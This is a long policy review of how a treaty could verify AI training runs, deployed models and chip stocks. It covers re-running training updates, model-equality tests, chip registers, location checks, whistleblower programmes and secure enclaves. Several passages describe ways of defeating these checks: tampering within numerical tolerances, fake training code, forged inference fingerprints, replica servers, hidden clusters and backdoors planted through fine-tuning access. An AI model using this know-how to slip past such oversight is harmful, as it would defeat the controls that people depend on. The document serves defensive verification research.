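In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address this gap by recording every update instead of occasional checkpoints. At each update, their software uses a fixed set of random numbers to reduce the weights to a much smaller set of numbers, then stores a hash of that set and hashes of the data. These records make it hard to alter a few weights unnoticed between two updates, so a cheat has to make larger changes or falsify the updates. The software also re-runs a random 1% of the updates.

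If a developer slips undeclared data into 500 updates, the chance that the software re-runs at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. With only ten such updates, the chance falls to about 10%. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' method did not reliably detect added data in the same comparison.

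Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, their system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. To keep the system fast, they rely on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and they assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter it. That assumption may be good enough for scientists who want to show that their results are honest. A government with full control of the machine and years to study the program would be much harder to defend against.

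Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update used the committed data and weights, then combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Inspectors would not need to re-run anything, but producing the proofs is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that can prove one update of a model with 10 million weights in just under a second. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one update of the model in the worked example could take almost 14 hours.

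### When honest runs differ

Even if a developer reports a training run honestly, repeating it can produce slightly different weights because computers round numbers. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips add up long lists of numbers during training, and different chips may add them in a different order. The small differences carry over into later updates and can grow.

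Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, and a developer could try to hide a deliberate change within that allowance. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the differences that arise without tampering by running the same training on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and used the results to set limits. They compared gradients instead of weights because later steps in an update can shrink the signs of tampering. They also looked at the whole distribution of differences, since a single average can hide a large change to a few weights.

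Within a fixed training set-up, limits set from the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. When Su and colleagues set wider limits using one dataset and applied them to another, the highest false-rejection rate was 1.1%. At that rate, an honest developer would have about a 67% chance of at least one false alarm if inspectors re-ran 100 segments. Inspectors would therefore need to repeat a rejected segment, perhaps on other chips, before accusing anyone of breaking a treaty.

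Su and colleagues then simulated cheating by skipping a tenth of the data in a batch, reusing an old gradient, lowering the numerical precision, or altering the inputs. The method detected the cheating every time inspectors re-ran the affected segment.

They also tried a more careful attack on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The attacker knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as it could while still passing. Without any check, the attack changed 86 of 100 targeted answers. When the attacker had to stay within the gradient limits, it changed none. When it only had to pass a version of the memorisation test from Choi and colleagues, it again changed 86. This did not test Choi and colleagues' whole method, which also includes re-running segments.

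Ordinary performance tests would have missed a similar attack. Su and colleagues changed all ten answers they targeted in an image classifier, but its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

The method added 14.3% to the computation needed to train Qwen3-4B, even though Su and colleagues kept evidence only every 2,000 steps. They studied further training of existing models, not training a large model from scratch, and did not cover attacks on the optimiser's stored averages. They also rely on the threat of losing a financial deposit to prevent cheating, which might deter a cloud company but is unlikely to deter a state that wants a military advantage.

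Inspectors could avoid most of the uncertainty by requiring calculations to run in a fixed order, so that honest runs match exactly. This would make cheating harder to hide, but it can slow training and restrict the developer's choice of hardware.

### Checking the code

Re-running the declared code can reproduce the declared weights exactly even if the code does no training. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that reads finished weights hidden in the data and copies them into the model, so inspectors who ran it would get the weights they expected.

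Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to divide their code into three separate parts. One makes predictions and calculates the error, another computes the gradient, and the third uses the gradient to update the weights. Inspectors could keep the parts isolated and replace the gradient calculation with their own. The update code would then have no access to the training data, so it could not copy weights from that data. Inspectors, perhaps helped by an AI model that reads code, could concentrate on the prediction code, where cheating would still be possible.

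Developers might have to prepare a second version of their code for this purpose, because fast training programs often mix these steps. Inspectors could compare the results of the two versions. They could also keep the committed code and re-examine it years later with better tools, which might deter a developer that expects to evade only today's methods.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

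Reinforcement learning makes it harder for a developer to commit to the training data. The model's scored attempts at tasks become training data, and because the model produces them during the run, the developer cannot fix their order beforehand. Choi and colleagues excluded reinforcement learning from their method for this reason. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the exclusion matters more than it did in 2023.

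The developer could still commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the rules for producing attempts, and then record each attempt as the model makes it. Inspectors could repeat some attempts from the relevant checkpoint, check the scores and re-run the update. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors should also check that the developer did not generate data in a way that would help it forge a record. Nobody has shown that these steps would make up for the loss of a fixed order.

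*Auditability Is Not One Property* describes a system that records every step of reinforcement learning in a chain of hashes. An exact replay shows that nobody has changed the record since it was made and that the same environment can reproduce the recorded steps, but not that the claimed training procedure produced them.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the estimate of 6 × N × D. Producing a token takes about 2 × N operations, and the developer may discard many attempts without training on them. Inspectors who counted only the data used for training could mistake the extra computation for a hidden run, and a developer could invent discarded attempts to conceal a real one. The training record would therefore have to include the discarded attempts.

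If a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation, inspectors can re-run every segment of the training and find it exactly as declared without learning which model wrote the answers. To find out where the data came from, Baker and colleagues propose tracing a random sample of it. For each item, the developer could point to its place in a public dataset, name the company that supplied it, or produce the program that generated it. In the last case, inspectors could re-run the program and ask for the training record of the model it used.

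Checking training data that another model wrote would be difficult if the data came from a competitor's service, since the developer would not have that model's weights or records. A treaty would also have to specify whether the computing power used to train the larger model counts toward the smaller model's total. A developer might use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, have it write training data for a smaller one, and declare only the 10²⁵ operations used to train the smaller model.

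### Is the deployed model the one that inspectors evaluated?

Once inspectors have verified a training run, they can check that it produced the evaluated model by comparing hashes, as Scher and Thiergart proposed. Baker and colleagues suggest that every model in large-scale use have a declared training history of this kind. But even if the files match, the developer's servers could be running something else.

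*FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes that a company could make to a public AI service to save money: using a smaller model, storing the weights with less precision, skipping layers, shortening the system prompt or allowing less reasoning. If the company did this for only a small share of requests, customers could not tell from the text they received. A party to a treaty might do the same to hide a more dangerous model.

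Inspectors can check for a substituted model by comparing outputs. In a model equality test, they calculate whether answers from the public service differ from those of their own copy of the weights by more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers per question, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting various changes, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Without the weights, inspectors can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. An institute such as AISI could save the answers from its evaluation, but a difference after release would show only that something had changed, perhaps just a filter.

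Re-computing individual answers gives stronger evidence. The server uses random numbers to choose each token according to the model's probabilities. If inspectors know the seed for those numbers, they can work out which tokens the evaluated model should have chosen. *DiFR* (2025) reports that, within 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly distinguished a normal model from one with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Rounding still causes small differences, but Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to control them with little overhead when a model is only answering questions.

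Such checks would also help honest companies. A bug in Anthropic's service that prevented its model from choosing the most likely tokens went undetected for weeks.

A server can also store a compact fingerprint of the activations behind each answer, as a system called TOPLOC does. Inspectors then run the text through the evaluated model and compare fingerprints. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a developer could defeat this check by writing the answer with a different model, running the finished text through the evaluated one, and storing that fingerprint, which would match. Shared seeds make this much harder, because the evaluated model would have to generate nearly every token of the answer.

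Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a committed model produced an answer, but they are slow. *From Models to Services* cites a system that handles models with up to 13 billion weights and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. That speed might suit an occasional check, but not every request to a busy service.

The developer must not know in advance which answers inspectors will check. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for models spread across many computers, chooses which answers to check only after the computers have committed to their results. Test requests also look the same as ordinary ones. Inspectors could similarly ask the developer to commit to a log of all requests and answers, and then draw a sample from it. The log would include private uses of the model, which inspectors could not check through a public website.

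If 3,000 answers sampled at random from the log all matched, inspectors could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the developer had used a different model for no more than about 1 in 1,000 logged requests. This assumes that each check reliably detects a substitution. For the model in the worked example, 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly two hours on one chip at the speed assumed earlier. Checking the deployed model would therefore take far less computation than re-running its training, but the sample would not cover requests that the developer had left out of the log.

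## Why would inspectors need access to data centres and chips?

Inspectors could confirm every segment of a declared training run and still know nothing about undeclared runs. To rule those out, they would have to establish how many chips exist, where they are and what they are running. AI developers hold only part of the evidence for this, and much of it would come from factories, customs records, power supplies and employees.

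### What a hidden cluster could do

At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100, a cluster of 5,000 chips performs 2 × 10^18 operations a second. To reach the invented clause's limit, it would need

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^18 per second) = 5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 580 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 29 days. The table gives other sizes, and shows how the times shrink if better training methods produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation. The lower power figures follow Koopmanschap and Barten, who assume about 1 kilowatt per chip. The higher ones follow Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, whose estimate for a large cluster works out to about 1.5.

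| Hidden H100s | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 100–150 MW |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days | 10–15 MW |
| 5,000 | 579 days | 58 days | 5–7.5 MW |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 1–1.5 MW |
| 100 | 79 years | 7.9 years | 0.1–0.15 MW |

The longer a site can stay hidden, the fewer chips it needs to break the limit. A site of 5,000 chips could do so if nobody found it for 19 months. With five years, about 1,600 chips would be enough, although they would be old by the end. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state hiding a large run would have good reason to spread it over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would match the 100,000-chip cluster if the connections between them did not slow the training down.

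The same arithmetic shows how often inspectors would have to visit a declared site. An operator with 100,000 chips who knew that inspectors came once a quarter could complete a forbidden run between visits. If inspectors came on 12 random days a year, the chance of at least one visit falling during the run would be about 63%, and with 52 visits it would be about 99%. Inspectors would still have to recognise the run. For very large sites, they would do better with permanent staff, or with instruments that keep a record between visits.

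Algorithmic progress weakens all of these figures. If training became ten times as efficient, 500 chips could produce in 580 days what now takes 5,000 chips. The hidden run would use only 10^25 operations, which the invented clause allows, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten add that faster chips and training methods that need less communication between chips make any given limit harder to enforce. They found four proposals with a strict limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A cluster of 100 chips would reach the lowest of these limits in 289 days.

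### Ten methods and six approaches

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect forbidden training or data centres, and group them by whose agreement they need. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, which the table places roughly within the same groups.

| Consent needed | Wasil and colleagues' ten methods | Baker and colleagues' six approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | National intelligence, whistleblower programmes |
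| The state must admit inspectors | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Interviews with staff, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters |
| Chip makers must follow agreed design rules | Chip location tracking, reporting by the chip itself | Security features built into chips |

The categories in the table are less distinct than they appear. A foreign government might steal data on a country's electricity grid, but precise monitoring usually needs help from the power company. Whistleblowers can act without their government's consent, but a whistleblower programme works much better if that government promises not to punish them.

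The first group is mostly ready for use, since states already use satellites, spies and customs records to check other agreements. Inspections and interviews have also long been used this way. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until these have been substantially researched and tested.

They argue that each approach, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that using several together would cover the weaknesses of each. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5%. But satellites and power records are both less useful for smaller sites, so they could easily miss the same small site. Adding a method of a different kind, such as interviews, would probably help more than adding a second satellite.

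### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because very few companies can make the chips. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

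Inspectors at the factories could enter each chip's serial number in a register, then follow the chip through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking a factory's reported output against its floor area and its number of lithography machines. This gives only a rough maximum for output, and even small gaps in the register matter. If a factory made a million chips and the register missed 2% of them, those 20,000 chips could reach the invented limit in about 145 days.

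Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, but think that on the order of a million could remain unaccounted for. Most of these may belong to ordinary small companies, but others were smuggled. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 90 clusters of 5,000 chips.

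Customs officers can look for surges in chip imports, and banks can report unusually large purchases. Buyers can try to evade these checks by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. Customs and bank records would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

### Inspecting a declared site

At a data centre, inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to make sure that no one removes any chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could do this immediately, provided the state lets them in. Inspectors could also use numbered seals that show if someone has opened them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material.

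A simple count can be wrong because smugglers have an incentive to fill racks with non-functional replica servers for inspections while the real chips run elsewhere, as BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing servers at random and having them run a demanding calculation that a replica could not do.

Visits also take a lot of labour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, recommends keeping them for high-risk cases. An inspector could direct a video tour instead, but an operator might stage it or use AI to fake the footage. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, so 18 visits would cover between 1% and 5%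 of them. However, most of those sites hold few AI chips. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty could also allow challenge inspections, which a party can request at short notice when it suspects a violation.

Public accounts of the British and American testing agreements describe work on models and safeguards. The texts are unpublished, so it is unclear whether they also let officials count chips or enter a data centre. The European Commission can request access to a model's infrastructure to evaluate that model, but this power would not cover a search for undeclared clusters.

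### Searching from a distance

Satellite analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs a large cooling plant, often with towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller clusters are harder to spot, because the cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

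Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres can be reliably detected only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 chips. They base this on an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. One small open study cannot establish what intelligence agencies can see, and its sites were not deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that deliberate concealment would hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 5,000-chip site in the example falls below the detection limit even without concealment.

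Data centres also use electricity at a steady rate day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and large cold stores. Investigators looking for a 10-megawatt data centre would have a manageable list of suspects, but a 100-kilowatt one would be among millions of mid-sized business customers. A state could also put its data centre inside a power station, where the supply need not cross the public grid.

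Wasil and colleagues consider heat especially promising for detection because it is hard to mask, though they note that a state could pump it into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Cables could deliver the 150 to 200 megawatts it would need, and the sea would cool it. Thermal cameras would probably miss it except in calm, shallow water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better, but might not identify the source.

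Maintaining an underwater data centre would be a much bigger problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day, and technicians couldn't walk in to make repairs. A state could install many spare parts and connections, but that would be expensive and slow. It would also have to build the pressure vessels and lay the cables. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist, of which perhaps 20 to 30 could lay the necessary power cables, and other countries can track many of their movements. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is more likely to hide a data centre underground or in a disguised factory.

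### Instruments inside the data centre

Inspectors with access to a declared site could measure how much work its chips do. At 1 kilowatt per chip, the invented limit corresponds to

2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds × 1 kW ≈ 69 gigawatt-hours

however many chips share the work. Inspectors would add up the electricity that the declared work should have needed and compare the total with the meter. Because a run at the limit takes only about 8% of a 100,000-chip site's year, a small error in that estimate could hide one. The meters themselves can be accurate, but Baker and colleagues list the prediction of a workload's power use as an unsolved research problem. They also want inspectors to re-run some of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust.

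Network taps would give more detailed evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway device on the cables into and out of a data centre. It would work in three steps:

1. The device copies all traffic, computes hashes of it and adds the time.
2. Inspectors keep the hashes.
3. When inspectors later ask about a period, the operator shows that its declared work would have produced exactly that traffic.

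An undeclared job that exchanged data with the outside would leave hashes that the operator could not explain. The gateway is still a schematic design. Baker and colleagues also consider taps on the connections between chips, which would let inspectors see the data that a training run exchanges at each step. Engineers could add some versions to existing clusters, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Both governments would also have to examine the taps, because either might suspect the other of building in a way to spy.

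Inspectors could restrict the connections between chips as well as monitor them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the rest of the world. The chips could still answer users' questions, because a thousand tokens of text take up only a few kilobytes. To join a larger training run, however, they would have to exchange gradients with chips outside the group, and the slow links would hold this up. For a model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes per number, one full set of gradients takes up a terabyte. Scher and Thiergart think the limit could be imposed with minor changes to existing technology. It would be less effective if developers found ways to train with much less communication, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to.

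### Features built into chips

Some security features that inspectors could use are already common. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential Computing protects data while the chip processes it and can produce signed evidence of which software is running. With further development, a chip could keep a reliable log of its own work, so inspectors would not need to infer that work from electricity use or network traffic.

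Wasil and colleagues also propose chips that automatically report forbidden uses, such as connecting too many chips together. Nvidia has sold graphics cards with a related feature, which detected whether their owner was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A treaty would need a feature much harder to defeat, because a state has far more to gain than a miner and could modify a chip's basic software or take the chip apart in a laboratory.

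Older chips are another obstacle, because many lack adequate protection. Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips that chip can connect to. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed secure chip designs, tamper-proof enclosures and suitable taps as open problems.

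### Locating chips by signal

Location checks are closer to practical use. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to a chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. With several servers, inspectors can usually work out which country the chip is in. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Google reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

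Critics doubt that location tracking would stop a skilled smuggler. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that operators could route the signals through other computers, and that tracking would create new security holes. Rerouting works less well against a check based on delay, because a detour slows the reply and makes the chip look farther away. But if an operator extracted the chip's key, a computer in Malaysia could reply in place of a chip in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The results are encouraging but show little about how the method would perform on millions of chips or against an expert attack.

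An operator could also disconnect the chips. Inspectors would then know which ones were missing, but not where they were. A treaty would have to set a deadline for chips to report, and 30 days would be too long if 100,000 of them could stop reporting at the same time.

Hoefer's other main objection, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or train a model for a Chinese one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through cloud services a path of least resistance for organisations that cannot buy the chips. Inspectors would need the meters, taps or logs as well as the chips' locations.

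### Chip-security laws and the first large trials

The US Congress has been considering location checks to enforce export controls. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, from July 2025, would have accepted on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, or signals to landmark servers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it was not yet law.

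The chip industry's association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that signals were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

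Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of their chips for American government audits. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The trial is large for the field but covers only about half a per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. Cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia also have less reason to cheat than a state with a secret project.

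An export law would give treaty inspectors only part of what they need. The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States, and the results would go to American officials, so China could not use them to check American data centres. The results would also show only where the chips are. Foster plans to propose a stricter law that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect.

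A finished model's weights usually reveal little about the chips used to train it, but in November 2026 the American researcher Will Depue reported an exception. Training starts from pseudorandom weights, and the way a chip generates them depends on its design. Traces of these starting values can survive training. Depue found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts, in six models from four Chinese companies, according to Fakti.bg's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets*. He exactly reproduced 445 rows of one DeepSeek model's starting weights on a Blackwell chip, but not on an H100. His method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

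This is good evidence about the type of chip that produced the starting values, but it does not show how many chips did the rest of the training, where they were or who owned them. A developer who knows about the method could probably defeat it by generating the starting values on a different machine.

### What employees could reveal

Staff may be the best source of information about hidden clusters too small to see from space. Suppose 500 people know about a site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is about 99%. With 50 people, it falls to about 40%. The real chances could be much lower, because a state would choose loyal staff and tell each of them as little as possible. For this reason, Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as uncertain, though they consider them relatively simple and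 ready to use.

Financial rewards and legal protection can make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. Under an American programme for financial crime, whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three of them shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds, according to Wasil and colleagues. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to offer the same percentages for reports of chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill, which still needed the House's approval, would forbid employers to punish people who report lawfully and require officials to open an investigation of any credible report within 60 days. An investigation opened by that deadline could start soon enough to stop a training run on 5,000 chips, but a cluster of 100,000 chips could finish two such runs within the 60 days.

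A treaty would have to protect people from their own government as well as their employer. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews. If these covered all relevant staff, nobody would attract suspicion just by meeting an inspector. Inspectors could ask engineers separately about the same training run and compare their answers, or ask a construction manager what a new power line was for. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might one day make such interviews more reliable, but warn that governments could abuse it.

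## How could inspectors be given access without exposing secrets?

Inspectors who re-run training, read code and visit data centres would handle some of the most valuable secrets a company or state owns. The model in the earlier worked example has 500 billion weights, which take up one terabyte at two bytes each and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. Training it took 20,000 chips 87 days, or about 42 million chip-hours, which would cost more than $80 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If an inspector copied the weights, the inspector's government would get the model without that expense, and could then remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

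Training methods are even easier to take, because an inspector can remember an idea without copying a file. A confidentiality agreement would help little if the inspector's own government wanted the secret. In January 1999, American officials told The New York Times that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. A state that had broken no rule could therefore have a good reason to turn inspectors away, and other states would struggle to tell whether it was protecting secrets or hiding a violation.

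### The Access–Risk Matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the risks of each kind of access. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three online workshops and the views of 39 experts. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates eight types of access (the report's text counts six or seven) against seven security risks and one outcome, weaponisation. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to an attack that would be much harder without it.

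| Type of access | Risks with a "high" rating |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Jailbreaks |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation of the model, jailbreaks, weaponisation, access that continues after it should have ended |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model), accidental exposure |
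| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and surrounding software | Access that continues after it should have ended |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen passwords or keys, access that continues after it should have ended |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access, because an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor or remove a safeguard. This access includes fine-tuning, which has revealed more in experiments than any other form of deep access. They recommend that testers fine-tune in an isolated sandbox. If the developer then deleted the altered copy, the changes would never reach users, and most of the danger of manipulation would disappear.

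The ratings are based on published research, public incidents and expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some look inconsistent with the text, which describes queries and evaluation data as the least risky types overall, although configuration is the only type without a high rating. Few of the incidents involved outside testers. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Tlaie and Farrell also point out that some leaks require no skill or bad intent, such as when someone posts an access key online by mistake.

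Google, one of the companies that would have to grant access, supported the project. The matrix covers only private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, and excludes government regulators and law enforcement. Treaty inspectors would be a harder case. Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored actors among the main threats of theft, and a treaty inspector could work for a state that sponsors it. The contracts, staff vetting and expiring passwords they recommend would guard against careless evaluators and password thieves, but much less against inspectors whose government had ordered them to steal.

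### Five ways to limit what each side learns

Inspectors also have secrets to protect, above all their test questions. Questions about weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. The methods differ in whose secrets they protect.

| Method | Does it hide the weights from inspectors? | Does it hide the tests from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the developer's premises | Partly, because inspectors may see files but cannot easily copy them | No, if the tests run on the developer's computers |
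| Interface to the developer's servers | Yes, apart from what the results reveal | No |
| Secure enclave | Yes, if the chip is secure | Yes, if the chip is secure |
| Jointly trusted cluster | Yes, if neither side has tampered with it | Yes, if neither side has tampered with it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No |

**On the developer's premises**, guards can search visitors and keep phones and drives out of the room. Tlaie and Farrell questioned whether this was feasible in early 2025, mainly for political reasons: states may see foreign inspectors as an intrusion, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI model could summarize material too sensitive even for them. But a rival state would have little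 reason to trust a summary from the developer's own model, which could have been trained to leave things out.

**Interfaces** let inspectors run white-box tests on weights that stay on the developer's servers. Researchers already use such software, including NNsight, on open-weight models. The developer can also cap how much data inspectors take out. At one megabyte of results a day, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 2,700 years. A cap does less to protect training methods, because a description of a valuable one might fit on a page. The developer can also add random noise to the results, a technique called differential privacy, but this makes measurements less precise. Because the developer runs the servers, it can read every test, and inspectors cannot be sure that the tests ran on the right model.

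**A secure enclave** uses Confidential Computing to seal off part of a chip, so even the machine's operator cannot read what is inside. Each party checks the chip's signed report of its software before sending encrypted files.

AISI and Anthropic took part in a small trial of this method in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran it on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe:

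1. Each side supplied a mock version of its secret files.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write a test program.
3. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed the program, along with rules on who would receive the results.
4. The enclave received the real files, ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The "real" files were stand-ins too. GPT-2, a small public model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced AISI's secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on one call, and only 71 seconds of that went to transfer and computation. Enclaves slow the chip by less than 5%, so the main burden was on people's time. The researcher could see the model's architecture in the trial, which would be a serious drawback with a secret model. Trask and colleagues also warn that a large cluster of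 enclaves could leak information through the timing of messages between its chips.

In a later trial with real secrets, the research institute AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. This is good evidence that the method works for black-box tests of a small model, though OpenMined was describing its own software. The enclaves ran in Google's cloud, so keeping the questions secret depended on the chips protecting data from the company that operated them. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

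Not every AI chip supports enclaves. Google's TPU chips did not as of October 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-funded state. Someone also has to vouch for the enclave. Nvidia and Microsoft did this in the 2024 trial, but the Chinese government, for example, might not trust two American companies to do it.

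**A jointly trusted cluster** is a small data centre that both sides check and guard. The developer could bring its encrypted weights and data, the inspectors could bring their program, and only an agreed result, such as "match" or "no match", would leave the building. The cluster would not need to be huge because inspectors would re-run only a sample of the training. But Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". Each side would have to rule out hidden flaws in chips that the other side, or one of its allies, might have designed. Baker and colleagues say that both the clusters and a method for checking a finished chip against its design still need work.

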